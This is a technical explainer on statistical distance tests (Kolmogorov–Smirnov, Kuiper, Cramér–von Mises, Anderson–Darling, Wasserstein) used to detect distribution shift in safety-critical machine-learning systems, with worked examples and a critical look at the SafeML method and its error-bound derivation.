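# Statistical distance tests for detecting distribution shift at run time in safety-critical machine learning, including SafeML

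## Why a trained model needs a monitor for changed data

A distribution-shift monitor is a program that runs alongside a trained machine-learning model and compares the data the model receives in use with its training data. It raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Engineers want such monitors most in safety-critical systems, such as driver assistance, medical diagnosis and aircraft landing aids, where a wrong output can injure someone. Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues introduced one family of these monitors, SafeML, in 2020. SafeML uses statistical distances, which measure how far apart two distributions or samples are, and computes them from empirical cumulative distribution functions (ECDFs). An ECDF gives, for each value x, the share of a sample that is at most x. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists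 uses of SafeML from network security to the inspection of wind-turbine blades, and notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites the method.

To build a traffic-sign classifier for a car, engineers collect photographs of signs, people label each one with the right answer, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels. The engineers then test it on labelled photographs they had held back. If it gets 99 in 100 right, that figure holds for photographs like the ones in the test. Once the car is on the road, nobody labels the images, so nobody can count the errors, and the classifier still names a sign for every image, even when the lens is fogged.

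Medicine has better records of how models perform after release than the car industry has published. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland from 2016 to 2018. Models that predicted death in hospital could stay effective for more than a year after training, then declined gradually. Cross-validation on the old data, the usual check before release, was a poor guide to how long they would last. In another study, which followed kidney-injury models over nine years, the models continued to rank patients correctly, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the true rates. Whether such a model has failed therefore depends partly on whether its users need accurate probabilities or only a ranking.

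### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model receives in operation. Guan and colleagues sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes, where X is the input (the image) and Y is the correct label (the sign).

In a covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes while the relation P(Y | X) between input and correct label stays the same. Snow, for example, makes images pale and low in contrast, but a person would still give each one the same label. The classifier may still make mistakes, because it learned the relation only from the kinds of image in its training data and has to extrapolate to others.

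In a label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change but what each class looks like, P(X | Y), does not. For example, a car that leaves the city for a motorway under repair passes far more roadworks signs. Suppose the classifier gets 99% of ordinary signs right but only 90% of roadworks signs. If roadworks signs make up 2% of the training data and 30% of the signs on the motorway, the change in frequency alone lowers overall accuracy from 98.8% to 96.3% (own calculation, with invented figures).

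In a concept shift, the relation P(Y | X) changes. Suppose a classifier has to output the speed limit in force, and a town-boundary sign means 50 km/h. If parliament lowers the urban limit to 30 km/h, the signs look the same but the correct output changes. Guan and colleagues give a medical example in which new clinical guidelines assign a different label to a patient with the same features.

### What a monitor of inputs cannot detect

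A monitor without labels has only X to work with. That is enough for covariate shift, at least in principle, and usually for label shift too. The overall distribution of images is a mixture of the class distributions,

P(X) = Σ P(X | Y = y) · P(Y = y), summed over all classes y,

so new class frequencies mean new weights in the mixture. P(X) then changes unless the classes overlap in such a way that two different mixes produce exactly the same images. Road authorities design signs to look different from one another, which makes that unlikely here, though the change can still be too small to detect.

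The monitor cannot detect pure concept shift, in which P(Y | X) changes but P(X) does not. Its decision depends only on the images it has collected and a fixed set of training images, so the probability of an alarm depends only on the distribution of the images, which stays the same. If the engineers have set the monitor to raise an alarm for 5% of collections when nothing has changed, it will still raise one for 5% after Parliament changes the correct label for town-boundary signs. Collecting more data or using a better distance measure does not help. If those signs are 5% of all signs and the classifier used to get them right, its accuracy drops from about 99% to about 94% (own calculation), while the expected distance stays the same.

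Monitoring the classifier's own outputs cannot reveal a pure concept shift either. Some monitors track a neural network's predicted labels, confidence scores or internal activations instead of the raw image. A fixed model calculates all of these from the image, so if the distribution of images has not changed, neither has theirs. Detecting a pure concept shift requires information from elsewhere, such as a sample of fresh labels or a notice that the law has changed. In practice, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, a changed relation often comes together with changed inputs. A monitor may then raise an alarm, but only because the inputs changed.

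### The parts of a run-time monitor

The monitors in this family share a simple structure. The reference set is the trusted training data, or a sample of them. The window is the group of recent operational inputs under comparison at one time (SafeML papers call it the buffer). A statistical distance δ compares the two, and the monitor raises an alarm when

δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε,

where P_ref is the distribution of the reference set, P_cur that of the window, and ε the threshold.

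The main difficulty is choosing the threshold ε. Two samples from the same distribution still differ by chance, so the distance between them is rarely zero, and a useful threshold must be larger than the usual chance differences. A two-sample test checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. It computes a p-value, which is the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed if they did. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a limit, often 0.05.

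The monitor's last step is to respond to the distance. If the distance is small, the car continues. If it is near the threshold, the monitor can gather more images before anyone acts. If it is large, the system hands over to the driver or to a fallback, such as speed limits from a stored map. SafeML includes a human in the loop for this step. A distance above the threshold does not indicate which remedy is right. The response gets less attention than it deserves. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. In those sources, detection and alerting are well covered and mostly automatic, while diagnosis and corrective action get much less coverage.

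### A window of images, or one image

The test above examines a group of inputs, and a positive result means that recent data differ from the training data. A second kind of monitor scores each input separately to find out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that the training distribution does not cover. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the task as detecting and rejecting such inputs, and names the European aviation regulator EASA among the authorities that stress the need for it.

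Neither kind replaces the other. Suppose a car passes one stop sign covered in stickers and 99 normal signs. One image in a window of 100 can move the window's ECDF by at most 0.01 at any point (own calculation), which is well within chance variation, so the window test will almost certainly miss the stickered sign. At dusk, a single image darker than the training median is unremarkable, because half of the training images are too. A window of 100 such images is extremely unusual, with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰ if they were independent draws from the training data (own calculation).

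The dusk example also shows a weakness of window tests: images from one drive are not independent draws. The training set may well contain many dusk images, mixed with images taken at noon and in rain, while a window from one evening contains only dusk images. The test correctly detects this difference, but the classifier may still classify every image in the window correctly.

Guan and colleagues link the two kinds of monitor to two kinds of failure. Gradual drift causes a "soft failure", a slow decline in performance, whereas a single anomalous input can cause an immediate "hard failure". Some products monitor for both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a tool from the company Striveworks that compresses the data with a neural network. The tool then scores single inputs by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far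 a point lies from the centre of the data relative to their spread, and compares groups of inputs with two ECDF-based tests, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises.

A window also takes time to fill. If the car passes a sign every ten seconds, a window of 100 signs takes nearly 17 minutes, in which a car at 60 km/h covers almost 17 km (own calculation). A monitor that drops the oldest image whenever a new one arrives can react sooner, but it still has to wait until enough of the window comes from the new conditions. If that takes 40 images, the delay is almost seven minutes. A smaller window shortens the wait but lowers the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. A window of signs is too slow for a hazard that arrives suddenly and matters within seconds, whichever statistical distance the monitor uses.

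### When an alarm is right

A statistically real shift may be harmless. The car's designers care about harmful shifts, which lower the model's performance below what the application requires. An alarm decision then has four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift | Correct alarm: the driver or the fallback takes over | Missed shift: the car acts on unreliable answers |
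| No shift, or a harmless one | False alarm: a working system gives up control | Correct silence: the car continues |

Studies disagree about which alarms count as false and so belong in the lower left cell. An alarm is false if the event the monitor is meant to detect has not occurred. When a classifier copes with dusk, an alarm at dusk is correct if the monitor is meant to detect any change in the data, but false if it is meant to detect only harmful shifts. False-alarm rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both define the event in the same way. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) test whether the system's risk has exceeded a limit, and their method controls the rate of false alarms about that event. A distance between inputs gives no such guarantee. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review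 of 136 sources, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that methods which compare data distributions need no labels but may detect shifts that do not affect performance.

False alarms make a driver-assistance system less useful, because it keeps switching itself off, and they also make it less safe. If 10 of 2,000 windows contain a harmful shift, and the monitor detects 90% of these and raises an alarm on 5% of the rest, it produces 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve is correct (own calculation, with invented figures). With windows of 17 minutes, a false alarm comes roughly every five and a half hours of driving. After ten false alarms, a driver has good reason to ignore the next one. Naveed and colleagues report a similar effect among engineers in their 2026 review: badly configured thresholds cause alert fatigue and desensitize them, and 15 of the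 review's sources describe trouble with alerts and thresholds. Applying this finding to drivers is a modest inference. Each false alarm can also be dangerous in itself, because every handover requires the driver to work out the situation before acting. And a manufacturer with annoyed customers will be tempted to raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more shifts.

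### How common such tests are

Comparing distributions seems to be common practice, judging by what people write about it. In the 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues, 19 of the 136 sources use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two empirical cumulative distribution functions (ECDFs), to detect drift in input data (own count from the review's tables). Eleven of these are formal publications and eight are gray literature, such as preprints, theses and company pages. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, appears in 12 sources. The review lists the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for safety monitoring in only one source, a 2022 SafeML paper by Farhad and colleagues.

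The 2026 review is by largely the same team, so it is not an independent check. It included only sources with some tie to practitioners or real deployments. In these sources, drift in input features is among the most commonly monitored properties, and distance measures are among the most prominent detection techniques. Concept drift, which may not be detectable from inputs alone, comes last, with two sources. Only one source concerns models that run on a device in the field, as a car's classifier does, rather than in a data centre or the cloud. These are counts of publications, not installed monitors, and 39 of the 94 sources are the websites of monitoring tools.

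Many monitors have been proposed without evidence that they work. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present an approach or a tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production.

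## How the distances are computed and what each one detects

SafeML compares the window with the reference set one feature at a time. A feature is a single number that describes an input, such as the brightness of one pixel or the length of a network message. For each feature the monitor has n values from the reference set and m values from the window, and it turns each list into an ECDF:

F(x) = (number of reference values that are at most x) / n

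G(x) = (number of window values that are at most x) / m

An ECDF is a step function that starts at 0, rises by 1/n (or 1/m) at each value in the sample, and reaches 1 at the largest. If the reference values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, then F(3) = 0.6, because three of the five are at most 3. Unlike a histogram, an ECDF requires no choice of bin width, and it keeps everything about the sample values except their order. When both samples come from the same distribution, their ECDFs stay close together.

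### Five ways to measure the gap

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between the two staircases:

KS = max |F(x) − G(x)|

The two empirical distribution functions change only at observed values, so a program needs to check only the n + m values in the two samples, as *Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (2024) sets out. If the KS distance for brightness is 0.3, the share of images darker than some brightness level differs by 30 percentage points between the window and the reference set, and the difference is no larger at any other level.

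The Kuiper distance adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other:

Kuiper = max (F(x) − G(x)) + max (G(x) − F(x))

This sum equals the largest difference between the samples in the share of values that fall within, or outside, some range (own derivation).

KS and Kuiper use only one or two points on the staircases. The Cramér–von Mises (CvM) distance uses them all. In the form that *Power Studies For Two-sample Methods For Multivariate Data* (2025) gives, it is the sum of the squared gaps at every value zᵢ in the two samples together:

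CvM = Σ (F(zᵢ) − G(zᵢ))²

The Anderson–Darling (AD) distance divides each squared gap by a measure of the chance variation at that point:

AD = Σ (F(zᵢ) − G(zᵢ))² / [H(zᵢ) · (1 − H(zᵢ))]

Here H is the ECDF of the two samples combined. The sum leaves out the largest value, where both the gap and the divisor are zero. Dowd (2020), in *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic*, explains that the division helps because the number of values below a point x follows a binomial distribution, whose variance is greatest where half the values lie below x and shrinks towards both ends. A gap of a given size is therefore stronger evidence in the tails than in the middle. AD multiplies a squared gap by 4 at the median and by about 101 at a point with 1% of the combined values below it (own calculation).

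The Wasserstein distance is the area between the staircases:

Wasserstein = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

The Wasserstein distance is the minimum average distance that the values in one sample must move to match the other sample. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) therefore describes it as a measure of "horizontal" discrepancies. For two samples of equal size, you can compute it by sorting both, pairing their values in order, and averaging the distances within the pairs. If a new camera makes every image 10 grey levels brighter, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new brightness values is 10.

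The KS, Kuiper, CvM and AD distances use only the order of the values, so they do not change when an engineer converts Celsius to Fahrenheit or takes logarithms. *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) makes this point for KS. The Wasserstein distance is in the units of the feature, so changing from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 100. A single Wasserstein threshold for several features is therefore meaningless unless the engineers first put the features on a common scale.

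| Distance | Possible values | Depends on units? | Treatment of the tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0 to 1 | No | No extra weight |
| Kuiper | 0 to 1 | No | No extra weight, but more sensitive there than KS |
| CvM | 0 upwards, growing with sample size | No | No extra weight |
| AD | 0 upwards, growing with sample size | No | Extra weight |
| Wasserstein | 0 upwards, in the feature's units | Yes | Extreme values count by how far out they lie |

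The SafeML papers are inconsistent about which distances are bounded. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) states that ECDF-based distances do not stay between zero and one, which is wrong for KS and Kuiper. The follow-up on traffic signs, *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues), correctly limits this claim to Wasserstein, CvM and AD.

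### Two comparisons by hand

This example compares the reference values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with two possible windows. The shifted window is 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, with every value higher by 2. The spread-out window is 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, which has the same mean as the reference but more values at the ends.

| x | F, reference | G, shifted | F − G | G, spread-out | F − G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
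| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the shifted window, the largest gap is 0.4, so KS is 0.4. G never rises above F, so the other half of the Kuiper sum is zero and Kuiper is also 0.4. Each gap is one unit of x wide, so the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between F and G, is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2. This matches the two units by which every value moved.

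For the spread-out window, KS is only 0.2. Kuiper is 0.4, the sum of the 0.2 gap at x = 1, where G is higher, and the 0.2 gap at x = 4, where F is higher. The Wasserstein distance is also 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Kuiper is the same for both windows, but the Wasserstein distance is five times as large for the shifted window. CvM falls from 1.2 for the shifted window to 0.16 for the spread-out one, and AD falls from 6.56 to 0.76 (own calculations throughout).

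Kuiper responds more than KS to a change in spread, as the spread-out window shows. A wider sample has more low values and more high values than the reference, so its ECDF is above the reference on the left and below it on the right. KS is the larger of these two gaps, and Kuiper is their sum. Aslansefat and colleagues therefore recommend Kuiper over KS when two sets have equal means and different variances.

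Kuiper needs a higher threshold than KS because chance also produces gaps in both directions, so its larger value does not by itself make it a better detector. In large samples, the 5% thresholds for Kuiper and KS are in the ratio 1.75 to 1.36. With two equal and opposite gaps, Kuiper raises an alarm when each is about 36% smaller than KS would require. With a gap in only one direction, the gap must be about 29% larger for Kuiper to raise an alarm than for KS (own calculations).

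Software versions of these distances also differ. Dowd gives formulas for CvM and AD that use absolute gaps instead of the usual squared gaps, which raises the shifted window's CvM distance from 1.2 to 3.2. The sums also depend on sample size. If every value in both samples occurs twice, KS stays at 0.4 but CvM doubles to 2.4 (own calculations). An engineer who takes a CvM threshold from a paper therefore has to use the same formula and window size as the paper.

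### From a distance to a test

For KS, a simple formula gives the threshold. With large samples, the test rejects the idea of a common distribution when

KS > c(α) · √((n + m) / (n · m))

where α is the share of alarms the engineers accept when nothing has changed. For α = 5%, c is 1.36. A reference set of 10,000 values and a window of 100 give a critical value of 0.137. A reference set of a million lowers it only to 0.136, whereas a window of 1,000 with the original reference set lowers it to 0.045 (own calculations). The smaller sample sets the limit, and in a run-time monitor that is nearly always the window.

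The same formula gives KS critical values for brightness, temperature and message length because the KS statistic depends only on the order of the values. If both samples come from the same continuous distribution, every way of interleaving their values is equally likely, whatever that distribution is. Ramdas and colleagues derive the large-sample result and show that the chance variation of the Wasserstein distance, by contrast, depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so no general table of critical values can exist for it.

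In fairly small samples, the usual KS p-values are very conservative, as Dowd notes, so the test raises false alarms less often than its nominal rate but also misses more real shifts. *Some notes on biasedness* proves that when the two samples differ in size, there are significance levels and shifts for which the KS test rejects less often than it does on unchanged data. The theorem proves only that such cases exist, but a monitor normally compares samples of unequal size.

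A permutation test does not need the formula and works for all five distances. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) describes the procedure for KS and notes that it also suits small samples and non-continuous data, such as pixel values, which have 256 levels.

1. Compute the distance between the reference set and the window.
2. Pool all n + m values and discard the record of which sample each came from.
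3. Pick n of them at random, without replacement, as an artificial reference set. The other m form an artificial window.
4. Compute the distance between these two.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say s = 999.
6. Count the artificial distances that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by s + 1. The result is the p-value.

If the distribution has not changed, the real split is one of many equally likely splits, so its distance has a 5% chance of ranking among the top 5%.

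With five values in each sample, there are only 252 possible splits, so all of them can be checked. For the shifted window, 220 splits give a KS distance of at least 0.4, for a p-value of 0.87, and 36 give a Wasserstein distance of at least 2, for a p-value of 0.14 (own calculations). Neither p-value is close to significance, but the data look mildly unusual by the Wasserstein distance and entirely ordinary by the KS distance.

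The bootstrap version changes only step 3. The program draws n values from the pool with replacement, so a value can turn up several times or not at all, and then draws m values in the same way. A permutation test keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size, while the bootstrap does so only approximately, with the approximation improving as the samples grow.

Both procedures assume independent values, so they raise too many alarms on consecutive video frames. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, so a monitor that tests every new window risks another false alarm each time.

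### Which distance detects which change

Dowd used simulations to compare the power of the ECDF tests, computing all p-values by resampling so that every test had the same 5% false-alarm rate. He ran several thousand trials for each setting, each comparing two samples of 50 values. When the second sample had a different mean, CvM, AD and Wasserstein had about equal power, and KS and Kuiper had less. When it had a different variance, Kuiper and Wasserstein had more power than KS, CvM and AD.

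Dowd also tested harder cases, in which the second sample came from a mixture of two normal distributions rescaled to the same mean and variance as the first. His own new statistic, DTS, performed best in these cases, and Kuiper came second. DTS is the Wasserstein area with an Anderson–Darling weight at each point. In one mixture, at a sample size where DTS detected the difference 71% of the time, Wasserstein detected it 38% of the time. Dowd chose the test cases himself, and all of them used normal distributions or mixtures of them, so the margin may be smaller elsewhere. The idea behind DTS is close to the mixed Wasserstein–Anderson–Darling measure that Aslansefat and colleagues included in the first SafeML study.

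None of the older five distances was best throughout the simulations. KS is the one most often used in practice, but an engineer who expects a slow drift in brightness has good reason to avoid it. Kuiper or Wasserstein is a better choice if the likely fault is a sensor that grows noisier, so that its readings scatter more widely around the same average. AD is better for a fault that produces a few extreme readings. For example, if 5% of a window's images are completely black, they open a gap of about 0.05 between the ECDFs at the low end, far below the KS threshold of 0.137 for a window of 100. Some tests do not use ECDFs at all, such as the Epps–Singleton test, which compares samples through their characteristic functions.

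### A small p-value does not mean a large shift

Ramdas and colleagues consider only consistent tests, whose power approaches 100% as the samples grow, however small the difference between the distributions. Statisticians want this property, but with large samples it can make a monitor raise alarms over differences too small to matter.

Suppose image brightness follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 grey levels, and a new camera lens raises the average by 0.8 levels, too little for anyone to see. The true CDFs then differ by at most 0.008. The table shows the 5% critical value of KS when the window and reference set are the same size (own calculations).

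| Values in each sample | Critical value of KS | Is a gap of 0.008 significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | No |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | Yes |

The shift is the same in every row. At about 58,000 values per sample, the critical value drops below the true gap, and at a million, the p-value for a gap of this size is below 10⁻²⁷. If the average instead rises by 20 levels, 25 times the shift in the table, and the monitor has a window of only 30 images, the true gap is about 0.2. If the observed distance equals that gap, the p-value is about 0.19 even with a very large reference set (own calculation). The test therefore raises an alarm for the trivial shift but misses the large one. A p-value depends on both the size of the shift and the amount of data, so it cannot rank shifts by size unless the sample sizes stay fixed.

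The distance is a better guide than the p-value to the size of a shift, and engineers can use both. Aslansefat and colleagues' traffic-sign monitor keeps only distances with a p-value below 0.05, to filter out differences that may be due to chance. It then compares the rest with a threshold set by a safety expert to assess the size of the shift.

A distance computed only from the two ECDFs can't measure harm, because the ECDFs contain no information about which features the classifier uses. For example, a strip of tape can turn a 3 into an 8 by changing only a few pixels. An engineer who wants to use a distance threshold to indicate harm therefore needs labelled data to establish how distance relates to errors.

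### Testing many features at once

A monitor that tests 20 independent features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a window where nothing has changed (own calculation). The problem is far worse for images because they have many more features. The traffic-sign monitor of Aslansefat and colleagues tests each of the 2,700 features in a 30 × 30 pixel, three-colour image at the 5% level. Even if the new images come from the same distribution as the old ones, about 135 of these tests will be significant on average (own calculation). The paper describes no correction for these false positives. The result may still be useful as a map of where two sets of images differ, but an alarm triggered by any significant pixel would sound for almost every window.

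The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. With k tests, the monitor compares each p-value with α/k instead of α. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false alarm is at most k · α/k = α. This holds even if the features are dependent.

For 2,700 tests the limit becomes 0.05/2,700, or about 0.0000185. The critical value of KS for a window of 100 and a very large reference set then rises from 0.136 to 0.241 (own calculation), and the monitor misses every shift whose distance falls between those values. The traffic-sign study used 1,000 bootstrap samples per test, so by the counting rule above, its smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, about 54 times the limit. Each pixel would need about 54,000 resamples to reach the limit (own calculation). That is a heavy load for a car's computer, though engineers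 can reduce it by using the KS formula or by calculating critical distances in advance.

The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when features are correlated. Neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together, so 2,700 pixel tests give far fewer than 2,700 independent chances of a false alarm. The actual false-alarm rate therefore falls below 5%, and the tests miss more real shifts. Bonferroni works best when a shift is strong in a few features, such as a dead column on a camera sensor. All 2,700 tests can miss a slight darkening of the whole picture that a single test on average brightness might detect.

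### Changes in how features combine

Some shifts leave each feature's own distribution unchanged. The standard example is XOR data, which have two features that each take the value 0 or 1. One class holds the points (0,0) and (1,1), and the other holds (0,1) and (1,0). In both classes, each feature is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the ECDFs coincide for each feature and all five distances are zero.

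Suppose one class consists of the points (0,0) and (1,1) in equal numbers, and the other of (0,1) and (1,0) in equal numbers. If the reference set contains only the first class and the window only the second, the two sets share no inputs. A monitor that tests each feature separately still computes a distance of zero, however much data it collects, because each feature is 0 half the time and 1 half the time in both sets. SafeML compares data class by class, but this does not help if the classifier puts (0,1) and (1,0) into the wrong class. SafeML sorts the window by the classifier's decisions, so it compares these points with the wrong class's training data and again finds no distance (own reasoning).

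Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how the features relate to each other. For example, two thermometers on one machine normally rise and fall together. If one starts to repeat yesterday's readings, both still produce their usual range of temperatures, but they no longer move together. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce data, cites controlled experiments in which feature-by-feature KS tests performed close to chance when only the correlation between features changed. Kernel-based tests such as maximum mean discrepancy, which compare whole inputs, did not have this problem.

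In the study's own results on two data streams, SINE and MIXED, KS on each feature detected 0% of the drifts, while maximum mean discrepancy and a KS test on projections of the data detected 100%. But the data for these two multi-feature tests included the correct class as a column. According to the paper, their success may come from that column's frequencies, its link with the inputs, or both. A monitor without labels has no such column, so it should not be expected to match the 100%.

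In the XOR example, projection onto the sum of the two features gives the first class the values 0 and 2, and the second the values 1 and 1. Between the classes, KS is then 0.5 and both Kuiper and Wasserstein are 1 (own calculation). The distances are zero for either feature alone but large for the sum, because the sum depends on the combination of both features. The difference of the two features would work as well.

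Few people compare the full joint distributions using multidimensional versions of these distances. Ramdas and colleagues explain that ECDFs are hard to estimate in many dimensions and that, with d ≥ 3 features, the error in the estimated Wasserstein distance shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d). With ten features, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data (own calculation). Testing every pair of features is also difficult for images, because 2,700 pixel values form about 3.6 million pairs and the Bonferroni correction would have to cover them all.

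## The first SafeML study: synthetic data and network intrusions

Aslansefat and colleagues presented SafeML in 2020 at a peer-reviewed symposium on safety assessment. Besides detecting distribution shift, they proposed to estimate how accurate a classifier still is on unlabelled data, using statistical distances alone. They supported this proposal with a mathematical argument, experiments on synthetic data, and a study of recorded network attacks.

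### The procedure

The method has one phase before deployment and another during operation. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) describes the method most clearly.

Before deployment:

1. Engineers train the classifier on a trusted dataset, whose labels they assume to be correct, and check its performance.
2. They store the ECDF of every feature for every class. An intrusion detector with 6 classes and 80 features needs 480 of them.

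In operation:

3. The monitor collects unlabelled inputs until the window is full.
4. The classifier assigns a class to each input, and the monitor sorts the window by these predicted classes.
5. For each predicted class and each feature, the monitor computes the distance between the window's ECDF and the stored one. (A later version also discards distances whose p-values are too high.)
6. If the distance is below a threshold, the system trusts the classifier and logs the distance. If it is slightly above, the monitor collects more data and tries again. If it is far above, the system switches to an alternative or calls a human operator.

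Farhad and colleagues point out that the 2020 paper does not specify a window size or a threshold. The paper also has no rule for combining hundreds of distances into one decision. The SafeML software's documentation still leaves window size and threshold to experts on each application.

### The monitor depends on the classifier it checks

The stored ECDFs come from correctly labelled data, but the groups in the window are based on the classifier's own decisions, which Aslansefat and colleagues call "untrusted labels". An input that the classifier mislabels therefore goes into the wrong group and is compared with data from the wrong class.

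Suppose an intrusion detector uses a single feature, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The feature averages 0 for attacks and 4 for normal traffic. The two classes are equally common, and the detector labels everything below 2 an attack, which is right 97.7% of the time. If the attackers then change their tools so that their traffic looks exactly like normal traffic, accuracy falls to 50%. In a window of 100 connections, the detector labels about 98 as normal, and the true KS distance between this group and the stored normal traffic is only 0.02. The group of predicted attacks has about two members, too few for a useful test (own calculations). An operator might notice that the detector reports fewer attacks, but SafeML does not compare class frequencies, and the drop could also mean that there were fewer attacks.

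SafeML does better with a partial change. If the attacks move only halfway, to an average of 2, half of them cross the detector's boundary. The KS distance is then 0.57 for the predicted attacks and 0.18 for the predicted normal traffic. With the true labels, it would be 0.68 for the attacks (own calculations).

Sorting by class also has the advantage that the monitor does not raise an alarm merely because the mix of classes has changed. In a label shift, such as a rise in the share of roadworks signs, the inputs in each group still look the same. For the same reason, the monitor is likely to miss any fall in accuracy that the new mix causes.

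### From the Chernoff bound to the KS distance

Aslansefat and colleagues begin their mathematical argument with a classifier that has to separate two classes. Where the classes overlap, some errors are unavoidable. The best possible classifier picks the more probable class at each input value x, so it is wrong with the probability of the other class:

P(error | x) = min[P(Class 1 | x), P(Class 2 | x)]

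Averaging this over all x gives the total error, but the integral is often too hard to compute. The Chernoff bound gets around this with the inequality min(a, b) ≤ a^λ · b^(1−λ), which holds for positive a and b and any λ between 0 and 1:

P(error) ≤ P₁^λ · P₂^(1−λ) · ∫ p₁(x)^λ · p₂(x)^(1−λ) dx

P₁ and P₂ are the class frequencies, and p₁ and p₂ are the probability densities of the inputs in each class. Setting λ = ½ gives the simpler Bhattacharyya bound, which the study uses. For normal distributions, this bound needs only the mean and variance of each class (and, with several features, the covariances between features).

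The bound can be higher than the error of the best possible classifier but never lower. Aslansefat and colleagues argue that this makes it suitable for safety work, because overestimating a classifier's error is not dangerous, although it may reduce performance. But a trained classifier can do much worse than the best possible one. If two classes do not overlap, the bound is zero, yet a badly chosen classifier can still be wrong half the time.

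To get from the bound to ECDFs, they consider a classifier with a single cut-off T. Suppose class 2 has the lower values, and the classifier assigns everything below T to class 2. It then makes errors on class 1 inputs below T and class 2 inputs above T. With equal class frequencies, their equation 13 is

P(error) = F₁(T) + (1 − F₂(T)) = 1 − (F₂(T) − F₁(T))

where F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative distribution functions of the two classes. This is too high by a factor of two, because each class supplies only half of the inputs. Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, gives the correct minimum error as ½ · (1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance, half the area between the two density curves. For two identical classes the error is then 0.5, the same as guessing. Aslansefat and colleagues expect a value of 1 in this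 case, which would mean that the classifier is always wrong.

The missing factor is a smaller problem than the next step. Equation 14 is

P(error) ≈ max (F₂(x) − F₁(x))

The right-hand side is the KS distance in one direction. But in equation 13 the error is one minus this difference. The paper drops the "one minus" without explanation, which reverses the relation between error and distance. The table shows the effect for two equally common classes with normal distributions and equal variances (own calculations).

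| Gap between class means, in standard deviations | KS distance | True minimum error | Bhattacharyya bound | Equation 13 | Equation 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.159 | 0.303 | 0.317 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.954 | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.046 | 0.954 |

As the classes move apart, the true error falls, and so do the bound and equation 13. Equation 14 rises.

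The Chernoff bound concerns how hard it is to tell two classes apart, whereas SafeML compares data from one class in training with data from the same class in operation. A larger distance between these plausibly means more errors, but the argument does not prove it, because the bound does not cover how a fixed classifier performs when the distribution of a class changes.

A narrow version of the claim can be proved. Suppose a classifier splits one feature at T, and let F and G be the feature's distribution functions in training and in operation for inputs that truly belong to the lower class. The error rate for that class rises from 1 − F(T) to 1 − G(T), an increase of F(T) − G(T), which is at most the KS distance between F and G. A small distance therefore guarantees that the error rate for this class has hardly risen (own derivation). But G depends on the true classes of the operational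 inputs, which the monitor does not have. The proof also covers only one feature, so it does not rule out harm from a change in how features combine.

### Estimated and true accuracy on XOR, Spiral and Circle

Aslansefat and colleagues first tested the distances on three standard synthetic datasets, each with two features and two classes. One is a version of XOR in which each class fills two opposite quarters of a square. In the second, the classes form spirals, and in the third, they form a circle. No straight line separates the classes in any of the three.

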